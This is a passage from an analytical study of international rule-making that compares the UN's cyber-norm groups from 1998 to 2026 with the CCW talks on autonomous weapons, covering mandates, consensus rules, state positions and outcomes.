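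A text counts as finished here when the main holders of the technology have agreed to it. The IADC's text was finished because the agencies that would have to follow it, including Russia's and China's, had consented. The EU's code had been through several drafts by 2015, but it was unfinished because the EU was still seeking both countries' consent in New York.

The same pattern might arise because space debris was an easier subject. Debris threatens every operator's own satellites, and the guidelines were voluntary, so agencies could finish them quickly and governments had little reason to resist. Cloning is useful evidence because governments also agreed on the central aim, a ban on cloned babies, but that was not enough to secure a treaty while its scope remained open. The comparison is imperfect, since a cloning treaty would have been binding and would have touched on beliefs about when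 life begins.

Finishing a text early also leaves governments that join late little chance to change it, and they may reject it for that reason alone, as some did with the code. COPUOS reduced this problem by giving its members four years to comment on the debris guidelines and rewrite them. It could accept the delay because the agencies and several national regulators were already applying the stricter version.

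## Cyber norms in small expert groups, 1998 to 2017

The norms for how governments should behave in cyberspace came from small groups that the UN itself had set up, whereas the space agencies finished their debris guidelines before taking them to the UN. At the General Assembly's request, the Secretary-General appointed the members of these Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). Five groups met between 2004 and 2017, and three agreed on a report. The 2015 report contains eleven voluntary norms, which are still the UN's basic standard for how states should behave online.

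### Russia's proposal and the American reply

Lavrov (1998), in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, forwarded a warning from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that the effects of "information weapons" might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. An attached draft resolution sought governments' views on whether the world needed legal regimes to prohibit the most dangerous kinds. The First Committee approved a milder text without a vote that November. The United Nations' summary of that text mentions a request for views on securing information systems and fighting crime, but no ban on weapons.

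Tikk and Kerttunen (2018), in *Parabasis*, suggest two Russian motives. The first Gulf War had shown how far ahead the United States was in military computing, and a treaty might slow American progress. The Russian government also wanted to control information at home after its experience in the Chechen wars. Its definition of information weapons included the mass manipulation of a country's population, so it could have covered foreign broadcasts and political speech as well as computer viruses. Both advised experts in the later groups, Tikk for Estonia and Kerttunen for Finland, so they saw the talks from the European side.

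The United States replied in 1999 that it was too early to write general principles. Britain argued that the law of war already governed the military use of these technologies. Both governments said a treaty could restrict the free flow of information. Sweden, speaking for the European Union, doubted that a disarmament committee was the right place for the subject. The legal arguments were serious, but they also suited the countries with the most advanced technology, which had the most to lose from a ban.

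### Five groups and three reports

| Years | Members | Chair's country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | Russia | No report |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Russia | Short report recommending further talks on norms |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Australia | Agreement that international law applies |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Brazil | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | Germany | No report |

The five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany sat in every group. Thirty-eight countries, about a fifth of the UN's membership, had a seat at least once. Iran and North Korea, which Western governments have accused of serious cyber attacks, never had one. The members were formally experts, but most were diplomats or officials who spoke for their governments. Andrey Krutskikh of Russia and Michele Markoff of the United States sat in both the first group and the last, so the main opponents knew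 each other well.

In *Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2005), the Secretary-General attributed the first group's failure only to the "complexity of the issues". The group's chair was franker, telling the First Committee that the members "spoke different languages" on essential questions, even with translation. They had not agreed on definitions of the main terms and interpreted international law differently.

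Hackers disrupted Estonian banks and government websites in 2007 and Georgian ones during the 2008 war with Russia. When the second group met in 2009, Estonia was a member and nobody disputed that the threat was real. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) warned that states might misread one another's actions in a crisis because they had no shared idea of acceptable behaviour. Its five recommendations were modest, and the first was to keep discussing norms.

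In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), the third group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable" to cyberspace. This settled, at least on paper, the question that had divided Russia and the United States since 1998. Tikk and Kerttunen describe it as a Russian concession, since Russia had wanted a new treaty. Russia also gained confirmation that state sovereignty covers computer networks on a country's territory, and the report left open the possibility of additional norms. The members did not explain how the law applied, and Tikk and Kerttunen conclude that the balance between the two sides rested on "settling on little".

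### The eleven norms

The fourth group met for four separate weeks between July 2014 and June 2015. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), it recommended that states:

- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices
- consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker
- not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts
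- exchange information and help prosecute terrorists and criminals
- respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression
- not damage critical infrastructure
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer appropriate requests for help from states under attack
- keep supply chains secure and try to stop the spread of malicious tools
- encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share the remedies
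- not harm other countries' emergency response teams or use their own for attacks.

Under most of these norms, governments should cooperate or look after their own networks. Only the norms on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams identify targets that governments should not attack. The United States had promoted both, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Under the infrastructure norm, a state should not attack systems that provide services to the public, such as electricity or water, or knowingly support someone who does. The experts left each country to decide which systems count. The norm applies only to acts that are intentional and "contrary to its obligations under international law". The report's summary omits the legal condition, which makes the norm look stricter than it is. In wartime, for example, an army may lawfully bomb a power station that serves the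 enemy's forces, so disabling the same station with malware would not breach the norm. Secretly planting malware in a power grid but never activating it may also fall outside the norm, since it arguably does not damage or impair anything.

Emergency response teams are the specialists who detect intrusions, warn other networks and help victims recover. The norm on these teams resembles the protection of medics in war. Under it, states should not harm the teams' information systems, and in return they should not use the teams for malicious operations abroad, because other countries would then stop trusting them. Unlike the other norm, it has no condition about international law, so its wording is stricter. It applies only to "authorized" teams, and some poorer countries had none in 2015. The group acknowledged that developing countries might be unable to follow its recommendations until they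 had the capacity.

Governments probably gave up very little by accepting the response-team norm. Attacking a foreign team would gain a military little and might cut off warnings that its own country needed. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly for a similar reason. The infrastructure norm restricts something that armed forces do want to do, which may explain why it has more conditions.

In December 2015 the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it. Endorsement took five months, compared with almost five years for the debris guidelines, and the Assembly did not rewrite the norms. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, Kastelic (2026) finds no state on record as explicitly opposing them. In later talks, however, Cuba and Iran questioned the norms' legitimacy, and Russia was among the states that questioned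 whether they worked.

The small format seems to have helped, since twenty people can negotiate wording more easily than 193 delegations. But the norms were also voluntary, and the group stated that the norms did not limit any action international law allowed. A binding text from the same twenty countries would have met much more resistance in the General Assembly.

### Proposals from outside the groups

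Many others were writing rules for cyberspace at the same time. China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct in 2011, and a larger group of sponsors submitted a new version in 2015. The expert groups "noted" both versions without adopting either.

Western governments preferred conferences and expert commissions. In 2011 Britain began the London Process, a series of conferences for governments, companies and civil society that moved on to Budapest, Seoul, The Hague and, in 2017, New Delhi. The hosts' closing statements contained non-binding principles for state behaviour. The most lasting result was the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which governments launched at The Hague in 2015 and through which countries and companies share skills with states that have fewer of them.

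The Dutch government also organised consultations on the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by independent lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations. These meetings, which Tikk and Kerttunen call the Hague Process, gave governments a detailed account of legal questions on which the UN groups had agreed only a few sentences.

In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty in which governments would promise not to attack companies or civilian infrastructure. Governments did not take up the idea. In April 2018, Microsoft and 33 other technology and security companies instead signed a pledge about their own conduct.

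The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace began work in June 2017, too late to influence the eleven norms. Its first chair, Marina Kaljurand, had been Estonia's expert in the last two UN groups. That November the commission called on states not to damage the "public core" of the internet, meaning the systems that route traffic and match names to addresses. France included the idea in its Paris Call of 2018, a voluntary declaration that governments and companies can sign, and the European Union used the term in its 2019 cybersecurity law. States have not added this protection to the UN's list of norms.

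The link between these initiatives and the UN norms is therefore weaker than it looks. The two attack norms came from a government with a seat in the group. Outsiders had more influence on how the norms were interpreted. For the United Nations' *Voluntary Non-Binding Norms for Responsible State Behaviour* (2017), scholars and other experts answered an open call and wrote a commentary on each of the eleven norms.

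### Why the 2017 group failed

The General Assembly explicitly instructed the fifth group to study how international law applies to cyberspace. The group's 25 members disagreed on three legal subjects.

- Self-defence is the right, under Article 51 of the UN Charter, to use force against an armed attack.
- Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The standard example is hacking back into the network behind an attack.
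- The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits how armies fight, for instance by forbidding attacks on civilians.

The 2015 group had avoided a dispute through careful wording. It referred to the "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" without mentioning self-defence. It also listed four principles of the law of war, with the qualifier "where applicable", but did not name that body of law. Western governments could read both passages as confirming their position, and others could say they had conceded nothing.

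In *Explanation of Position*, the US expert, Markoff (2017), rejected the final draft because it took no clear position on the three subjects. Markoff concluded that the governments resisting clear language believed they could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions". In the US view, stating what victims may lawfully do would deter attacks and restrain the victims' responses.

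Cuba objected to the draft, as Russia and China reportedly did, but only Cuba's explanation is public. It argued that the draft treated malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack, which the 2015 group had not done. It also feared that applying the law of war would legitimise "a scenario of war and military actions" in cyberspace, and it wanted states to settle disputes collectively.

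Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), by two lawyers who had edited the *Tallinn Manual*, says these arguments are political and make little legal sense. Its legal reasoning is convincing. Few cyber operations would ever be serious enough to count as an armed attack. The law of war also applies to both sides in a conflict, whoever started it, so acknowledging that it applies does not mean approving of war.

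The objectors' political concern is easier to understand, because explicit wording on self-defence would have helped the United States more than Cuba. A state that invokes self-defence has to know who attacked it, and the United States can trace attackers much better than Cuba can. According to The Cipher Brief, a Chinese negotiator said in 2015 that the United States does whatever it wants and then calls it self-defence.

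Both sides used the consensus rule to block agreement. Some governments would not accept the legal language, and the United States would not accept a report without it. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban had refused a weak text in the same way in 2011, but they already had a treaty to rely on. The United States had only the 2015 report, which remained in force whether or not the new group agreed.

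The refusal still set back practical work. The group's chair, Karsten Geier of Germany, told the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017) that members had largely agreed on how to put the eleven norms into practice. Their ideas included procedures for notifying another state of an attack and a scale for judging its severity. Geier spent weeks after the last session looking for a compromise, and most but not all of the experts could accept the terms. Lawfare called it a strategic mistake for the major powers to put so much effort into legal principles when practical measures were within reach.

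Size is a weak explanation, although Geier wondered whether 25 members were too many for frank discussion and too few to represent the UN. Cuba was new, but Russia, China and the United States had been in every earlier group, and their disagreement over self-defence was older than the enlargement. The new element was the American demand to replace the ambiguous wording of 2015.

Some commentators declared the process dead. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Turning down the heat on cyber norms* noted that the 2005 group had also failed and a successful one had followed. It attributed part of the alarm to the closed format, which left outsiders to guess what had happened. In 2018 the Assembly set up a new expert group and a working group open to every member.

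### Whether states kept the norms

The eleven norms came without inspectors or a body to judge complaints. Governments usually hide their cyber operations, so nobody can count the attacks they decided not to launch. Tikk and Kerttunen report that many governments tried to carry out the groups' recommendations, but most of these concern cooperation and domestic security. A new law or national response team is evidence that a government took the advice seriously, but it reveals little about what its intelligence services do abroad.

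The clearest early test of the infrastructure norm came on 27 June 2017, four days after the last group's final session, when malware later known as NotPetya spread through a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software. It permanently scrambled data at Ukrainian ministries, banks and energy companies, then reached businesses around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The American government estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

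That same week Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, had announced a different approach. According to ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead*, he wanted to work with "smaller groups of likeminded partners" to expose and punish offenders. The response to NotPetya followed this plan, though slowly. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The United States imposed sanctions in March, the European Union did so in July 2020, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers that October.

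If the attribution is correct, Russia broke the norm less than two years after the Assembly endorsed it, and its own expert had helped to write it. NotPetya also appears to violate the supply-chain norm, since the attackers used a software company's updates to reach its customers. Russia could dispute the first violation, because that norm covers only operations that break international law, and the 2015 group never settled which ones do. But Russia denied responsibility instead of defending the attack as lawful, which suggests that an open admission would have done it some harm.

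## Autonomous weapons enter the weapons convention, 2012 to 2021

Russia brought information weapons to the UN, but scientists and campaigners were the first to press for rules on autonomous weapons. Some scholars had been calling for a ban since at least 2004, and in 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against deploying them. In April 2012 the British group Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban. Governments paid little attention until November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report on weapons that could choose and attack targets with no human able to intervene.

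Charli Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that day that support from Human Rights Watch or the ICRC was the best single predictor of whether a weapons campaign became prominent. Carpenter also thought the report's focus on protecting civilians was the argument most likely to persuade armed forces and law-of-war specialists. A reader replied that this was a weak foundation for a ban because it depended on what machines could not do, an objection that has grown stronger as AI has improved.

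Ten organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2012 and launched it in London the following April. According to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017), the new campaign partly copied the landmine campaign and shared several of its member groups and leaders, including Jody Williams and Mary Wareham.

In May 2013 autonomous weapons came before the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented a report asking governments to suspend the development and use of these weapons until they had agreed on international rules. The Council can decide by majority vote, so no single state could have blocked a resolution. But the Council does not negotiate arms control, and the United States asked for a forum that dealt mainly with the law of war. That November the CCW's parties,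 under a French chair, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the next year.

### Why campaigners accepted a forum with a veto

Campaigners had left the CCW over landmines and cluster munitions because a few states could block a ban there. In 2013 they had nowhere else to take a treaty proposal. No government was offering to host separate talks, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, and even three years later only 14 countries supported a ban (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). Governments had also banned blinding lasers through the CCW before armies used them, and the campaign wanted the same for autonomous weapons.

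Access to CCW meetings also mattered because, as Horowitz and Macdonald note, campaigners could talk to officials directly there and coordinate with one another. Eleven of the campaign's member groups attended the 2016 review conference.

The choice of the CCW looked reasonable at first. Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich, wrote in October 2016 that autonomous weapons had climbed its agenda with unprecedented speed. No government was openly promoting them, and only Israel and the United States had argued that they might have benefits. He thought the talks could produce a consensus ban, partial restrictions, a voluntary code or nothing. But he also mentioned the CCW's reputation as "a place where good ideas go to die a slow death".

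### Four mandates in eight years

| Decision | Format | Task |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Informal meeting of experts | "Discuss the questions" that the technology raised |
| December 2016 | Formal expert group open to all parties | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations |
| November 2019 | The same group, for 2020 and 2021 | Consider and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework" |
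| December 2021 | The same group, for 2022 | Consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |

The verbs became slightly stronger each time, but none of the mandates allowed the group to negotiate a treaty.

The parties held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The chairs reported on their own responsibility, so no government had to accept or block a text. Much of the discussion concerned definitions. Some delegations called missile defences such as the American Phalanx gun "automatic" so that the talks would not cover them. Britain defined autonomous weapons as machines with advanced cognitive abilities, which would have excluded most weapons armies were likely to build soon. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) says that some governments complained about the missing definition in order to justify delay.

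The December 2016 review conference turned the meetings into a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Russia doubted that the subject was ready for discussion but did not stop the decision. Sauer had hoped for a strong mandate to prepare new law, but the group could only recommend options. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 under an Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, and made the first session depend on governments paying their shares in time. They did not pay enough, so the group met for only five days that year, in November.

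### The eleven guiding principles

The group agreed on ten principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's parties adopted all eleven that November. The main ones are that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under other principles, governments should check whether new weapons are lawful, assess their risks, and consider how to protect them from hackers and terrorists. They should not describe the machines as if they were people, or hold back peaceful uses of the technology.

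The eleventh principle holds that the interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful, and that the right amount of interaction depends on the circumstances and on what the weapon can do. It does not require a person to approve an attack. An army could follow all eleven principles and still use a weapon that chose its own targets, if its lawyers thought the use lawful.

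The parties also agreed that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the subject. That wording suited governments that wanted to keep the subject in a forum where they had a veto, since they could quote it against proposals for a different forum.

Germany's foreign ministry called the result an important milestone and even a "politically binding regulation". German coalition agreements had supported a ban since 2013, so the ministry had reason to present modest progress as an achievement. Campaigners thought the principles redundant and complained that the talks moved "at a snail's pace". Their view of the principles is closer to the text, because most of the principles are either existing legal duties or requests that governments merely consider something.

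### Which states resisted, and why

Sauer attributes the resistance mainly to the weapons' military value. A weapon that selects its own targets does not need a radio link that an enemy could jam or trace, and it can react faster than one that waits for a distant operator. One soldier could direct dozens of them. Armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, and had partial substitutes for landmines, but Sauer thinks they see autonomy as an advantage in almost every kind of fighting.

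The United States wanted to keep exploring uses that complied with the law of war, and argued that more precise weapons might spare civilians. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was willing to do so. Russia held that governments only needed to carry out existing law faithfully. India hoped the technology would help it catch up with more advanced armed forces. In 2018 China seemed to favour a ban on use but not on development, which would have let it keep building the weapons.

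These reasons would still exist in another forum. But the CCW allowed a few states to block a treaty because of them, even though by 2019 some thirty countries, 26 of them CCW parties, wanted to start negotiating one immediately.

### The review conference of December 2021

The pandemic disrupted the group's work in 2020. One five-day meeting was held late and partly online, and the second was not held. By December 2021 the draft report contained substantial proposals, including a mandate to "negotiate an instrument" in 2022, but the group removed them on the last day. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* blamed a few states, including Britain, India, Russia and the United States. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the members could not agree on a substantive report, so the chair summarised the discussions instead.

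The review conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty. Acheson (2021), who followed the conference for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that closed consultations had produced a compromise without a negotiating mandate. The parties gave the group ten more days in 2022 and, according to UNODA, told it to use the CCW's existing protocols as an example. Supporters of a treaty could cite that reference because the protocols are binding, but opponents could treat it as one option among several.

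Governments also failed to agree to Ireland's request for informal consultations on incendiary weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) quotes Ireland's complaint that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states". Since the blocked request was only for consultations, the difficulty of regulating AI cannot fully explain the obstruction.

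### Lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons compared

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They examined how campaigners described each weapon, recruited supporters and put pressure on governments, and whether they chose a suitable forum or tried to change it. Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the campaign's founders, so the criticism came partly from inside the campaign.

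They thought the campaign was good at recruiting. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and the UN Secretary-General had put the subject on his disarmament agenda. They were more critical of its argument and its plans for a forum, which they thought it had copied from earlier campaigns.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Blindness, which people could easily imagine | Photographs of victims and hospital data | No typical injury and no casualty figures |
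| Main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering of soldiers | Mines cannot tell soldiers from civilians | Machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians |
| What a treaty would ban | A recognisable device | A recognisable device | A function that almost any weapon could have |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None by 2020 |

Software may become better at recognising civilians, whereas landmines never will. If autonomous weapons one day followed the law of war as well as soldiers do, the campaign's main argument would fail. Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing from human dignity instead, because letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object, even if the machine picks the right target. This argument does not depend on the state of the technology, though governments that care mainly about casualties may find it less persuasive.

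They also advised the campaign to ask for a legal duty to keep humans in control of attacks, because banning a class of weapons would require governments to define it. An inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone was choosing its own targets. Sauer later illustrated how such a duty might work. A frigate that fires automatically at incoming missiles, for short periods on the open sea, could count as under human control, but a tank in a city would need a soldier to approve every shot.

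Horowitz and Macdonald had already objected that talk of "meaningful human control" only moves the argument to the word "meaningful". Governments would indeed still have to agree on what control requires, but a duty of human control can set different requirements for different situations, and this seems easier than drawing one line between autonomous weapons and all others.

Rosert and Sauer's third piece of advice was to stay in the CCW and contest its consensus rule. They thought an exit would fail because no government was ready to lead it. Canada and Norway had been fairly quiet, and Austria was the only EU member among about thirty countries supporting a ban. Research on norms suggests that a new norm spreads quickly only after about a third of all states, or more than sixty, accept it. Norway had started the Oslo Process after only 25 states signed the Swedish declaration, but Rosert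 and Sauer noted that those 25 included several European middle powers and that support was growing.

The shortage of supporters also weakens their own proposal. Under the two-thirds rule that Rosert suggested in 2021, a protocol would have needed support from 84 of the 125 parties, almost three times the number that wanted a ban. Majority voting could have helped only if many more governments supported a duty of human control than supported a ban. This was possible, since most governments said humans should keep control, but Rosert and Sauer regarded much of that support as lip service.

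### Whether the CCW can vote

Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), any party may propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to consider it if a majority of the parties agree. In 2021 a majority was 63 states, and no single state could have blocked the conference. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons did not use this procedure.

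The convention's phrase "in the same manner" does not say how delegates should adopt a protocol at the end of such a conference. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) do not settle the question, because Rule 34 only requires the conference to take decisions in accordance with Article 8. Rule 52 lets the conference waive the notice period for suspending a rule only "if no representative objects", which gives every state a veto. Rule 34 could have included the same condition, and its absence supports the view that a vote is possible.

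Opponents of a vote can cite custom. According to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), the president of that year's review conference affirmed that the parties had always worked by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. The UN legal opinion that Rosert relies on was written in 1995, before this statement. But the president did not call the practice an obligation.

The parties would also have to settle on a voting rule. Rosert points to Rule 18, under which a majority of the participating parties forms a quorum, but a quorum is the number of states that must be present, not the number that must agree. A president would have to rule that a majority was enough, and the conference would have to uphold the ruling, again without an agreed voting method. These texts do not forbid this, but it would take a president willing to provoke a confrontation and a majority prepared to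 see the military powers walk out. The expert group had less freedom, because its 2021 mandate explicitly required consensus.

### Carpenter's forecast

Carpenter was much more optimistic about the 2021 conference, arguing in World Politics Review soon after it ended that its failure would help the campaign. Campaigners had used the talks to find allies and learn the opposing arguments. When talks fail publicly, the states that blocked them look obstructive, and others have a reason to negotiate elsewhere. On this view, reforming the voting rules is unnecessary. Article 36 had similarly told friendly governments that complaints about CCW procedure were "pointless" and urged them to use the review conference to build a collective voice.

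Carpenter blamed the slow progress on the pandemic, which had reduced informal contact, on the lack of victims, and on disagreements among activists about what was wrong with the weapons. The campaign now needed a government with the money and commitment to host separate talks, and Carpenter suggested New Zealand, Austria or Germany.

The record partly supports this argument, since the number of countries calling for a ban roughly doubled between 2016 and 2020, while the CCW was discussing the subject. But the cluster munitions coalition more than quadrupled in the eighteen months after Norway took the talks out of the CCW, so the CCW may be useful mainly for finding a campaign's first allies. Carpenter also gave this account after the event. In 2016 Sauer had described the campaign as seeking a ban within the CCW, so campaigners probably did not plan to fail there.

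Carpenter ended by predicting that governments would not wait five years to meet again about a treaty, and that the next meeting "won't be in Geneva". Governments did meet again within three months, but in Geneva: the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) shows that the group met there from 7 to 11 March and again in July. The CCW talks continued there in later years, under a mandate that asked the group to report to the review conference of November 2026.

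## Cyber norms in forums open to all states, 2018 to 2026

Unlike the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons, the UN's talks on cyber security began in small groups, and they opened up only after the fifth expert group (GGE) failed in 2017. In December 2018 the General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions and set up two groups, one small and one open to all states.

### Two resolutions and two groups

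Russia sponsored the first resolution, which created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any member state could join. The United States sponsored the second, which created a sixth GGE with 25 selected members. The Assembly adopted the Russian text by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the American one by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, 2026, footnotes). At least 64 governments must therefore have voted for both.

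The Russian resolution also reworded the 2015 norms and presented them as a list of thirteen, which Western governments regarded as an attempt to rewrite an agreed text. They preferred to continue in a small group working from the original text. Many developing countries had never had a seat in such a group, so they had reason to support the open group.

Both groups agreed on reports in 2021, the OEWG in March and the GGE in May, partly by moving disputed material into separate documents. The OEWG's chair put proposals that lacked general support into a summary, and 15 members of the GGE set out their views on international law in a compendium. The GGE also agreed on wording about the law of war, the subject of Cuba's objection in 2017. Its members noted that this law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict.

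Having two groups probably helped as well, because if one had failed while the other succeeded, the failed group's sponsor would have lost the argument about format. Governments also knew that the talks would continue, because the Assembly had already voted for a second OEWG. The First Committee approved the second group in 2020 by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions, before either existing group had finished.

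### Who spoke in the second working group

The second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. It lost time at the start because governments would not adopt a programme of work until they had settled a dispute over which outside organisations could attend. In the first OEWG, objections had kept most of these organisations out. In 2022 governments accepted a compromise from Gafoor that still let any state object but encouraged states to do so sparingly.

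Between 71 and 92 states spoke at each of the eleven sessions, not counting those that let a regional group speak for them (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026, *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*). The number of African speakers rose from around a dozen to as many as 22. Women made 37 per cent of the interventions at the first session and 55 per cent at the sixth, partly because of a fellowship that trained women diplomats and paid for their institutional support. Even at the busiest session, fewer than half of the UN's members spoke, but that was more than twice as many as had ever sat in the first five GGEs.

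The new speakers had different concerns. Malawi described a breach of its passport system in 2024, and Costa Rica recalled attacks that had crippled its public services. Many of these governments wanted training, equipment and money, which UN diplomats call capacity-building, at least as much as they wanted rules.

The group's most practical product is a directory of contacts. Each participating government names officials whom other governments can reach with questions during a cyber incident, before assuming the worst. The GGE of 2015 had already recommended such a directory. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) dates the OEWG's decision in principle to 2022 and the launch to May 2024, nine years after the recommendation. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* lists making the directory a real tool for crises among the remaining tasks.

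### The programme of action and the single forum

In 2020 France and other governments proposed a programme of action, a permanent UN platform that would help states carry out the existing norms. Russia and its allies preferred further working groups, which could also draft new rules, and they later proposed a permanent open-ended working group (OEWG). In December 2022 the General Assembly again adopted two competing resolutions.

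| | French-backed resolution | Russian-backed resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 74 | 28 |
| Votes for, against and abstaining | 156, 7, 14 | 112, 52, 8 |
| Plan | A conference to set up the programme of action after the OEWG ended | All proposals to stay in the OEWG, which decides by consensus |

France and its partners had 156 votes, enough to found a new body over Russia's objections, but they negotiated inside the OEWG instead. Brazil, India, South Africa and other countries wanted a single forum because small delegations would struggle to staff two. A body without Russia, China and Iran would also have lacked three of the governments that Western states most often accuse of cyberattacks.

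Over the next two years the members combined parts of both plans into one forum. In 2023 they agreed that it would be permanent and the only one of its kind, and in July 2024 they settled most of its structure, including that it would make every decision by consensus. Its provisional title was "Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism". "Open-ended" came from the Russian side and "action-oriented" from the French. The supporters of the programme of action got their permanent platform but gave up the chance to write its rules by majority vote.

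### What the final report left out

The members negotiated the OEWG's final report in New York from 7 to 11 July 2025. Gafoor cut the draft from 45 pages to 28 and the planned thematic groups from five to two because some governments had raised what he called "red line objections", Digital Watch reported on 10 July. He issued the last version overnight and would not reopen it, and the members adopted it the next day. The table is based on the comparison of drafts in Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

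| Subject | Earlier drafts or proposals | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | A cyber operation may count as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one | Deleted |
| Law of war | A reference to a 2024 Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians | Deleted |
| New norms | A recommendation to compile states' proposals | New norms remain possible, but no recommendation |
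| Checklist of practical steps for the existing norms | Adoption | Further discussion |
| International law | A thematic group of its own | One topic among many in a general group |
| UN fund for capacity-building | Concrete steps, as African and Arab states asked | Postponed |
| Outside organisations | Written reasons for objections and a possible majority vote, as 42 states proposed | One state can object without giving a reason |

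Russia, Cuba and Iran were among the states that asked Gafoor to remove the sentence on the use of force. Russia, China, Cuba, Iran and several others also said there was no agreement on how the law of war applies. The European Union, the African Group and many Latin American and Pacific countries wanted the law of war in the text. The same dispute had ended the 2017 group, and opening the forum to all states had not settled it but only shown how many governments were on each side.

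Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) accuses Gafoor of removing agreed language on the applicability of international law, and Western governments of failing to insist on it. The first charge is overstated. Digital Watch's comparison shows that states reaffirmed that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace, including its ban on the use of force and its rules on settling disputes peacefully. The charge is fair for the law of war, but the 2021 GGE report still stands, and Gafoor presented the final report as part of a package with the OEWG's three annual reports. The omission stopped governments from building on earlier agreements but did not cancel them.

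Western governments helped remove the thematic group on international law. The United States feared that other countries would use it to promote a binding treaty, and the European Union thought it would separate the law from practical questions. The African and Arab Groups objected strongly to its removal. Egypt pointed out that developing countries lack the advisers and working papers that richer ones bring, and would be at a disadvantage in a general discussion.

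The United States also opposed any new UN mechanism for capacity-building, citing the UN's financial crisis. Developing countries therefore failed to get the two things they had pressed for hardest, a place to discuss law and a fund, although they got a thematic group on capacity-building.

Chile and Canada led the 42 states that wanted objections to outside organisations taking part to be explained and open to challenge. China replied that governments were using some non-governmental organisations to spread disinformation. Under the final text, the chair may consult for up to three months to resolve an objection, but cannot overrule it.

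One gain to set against these losses is a permanent forum. interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* credits the agreement with preventing a return to the competing groups of 2019 to 2021. Governments will no longer have to vote every few years on whether to continue the talks, and a single opponent cannot end them when a mandate expires. EU Cyber Direct points out a drawback, since approaching deadlines had pushed states to agree on texts. Members of a permanent forum can leave a meeting without a text and still continue the talks.

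### The Global Mechanism's first year

The General Assembly established the new forum in December 2025 as the Global Mechanism, whose full title combines the French and Russian wording. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary and a week of thematic meetings in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. The conference can change how the forum works but does not decide whether it continues.

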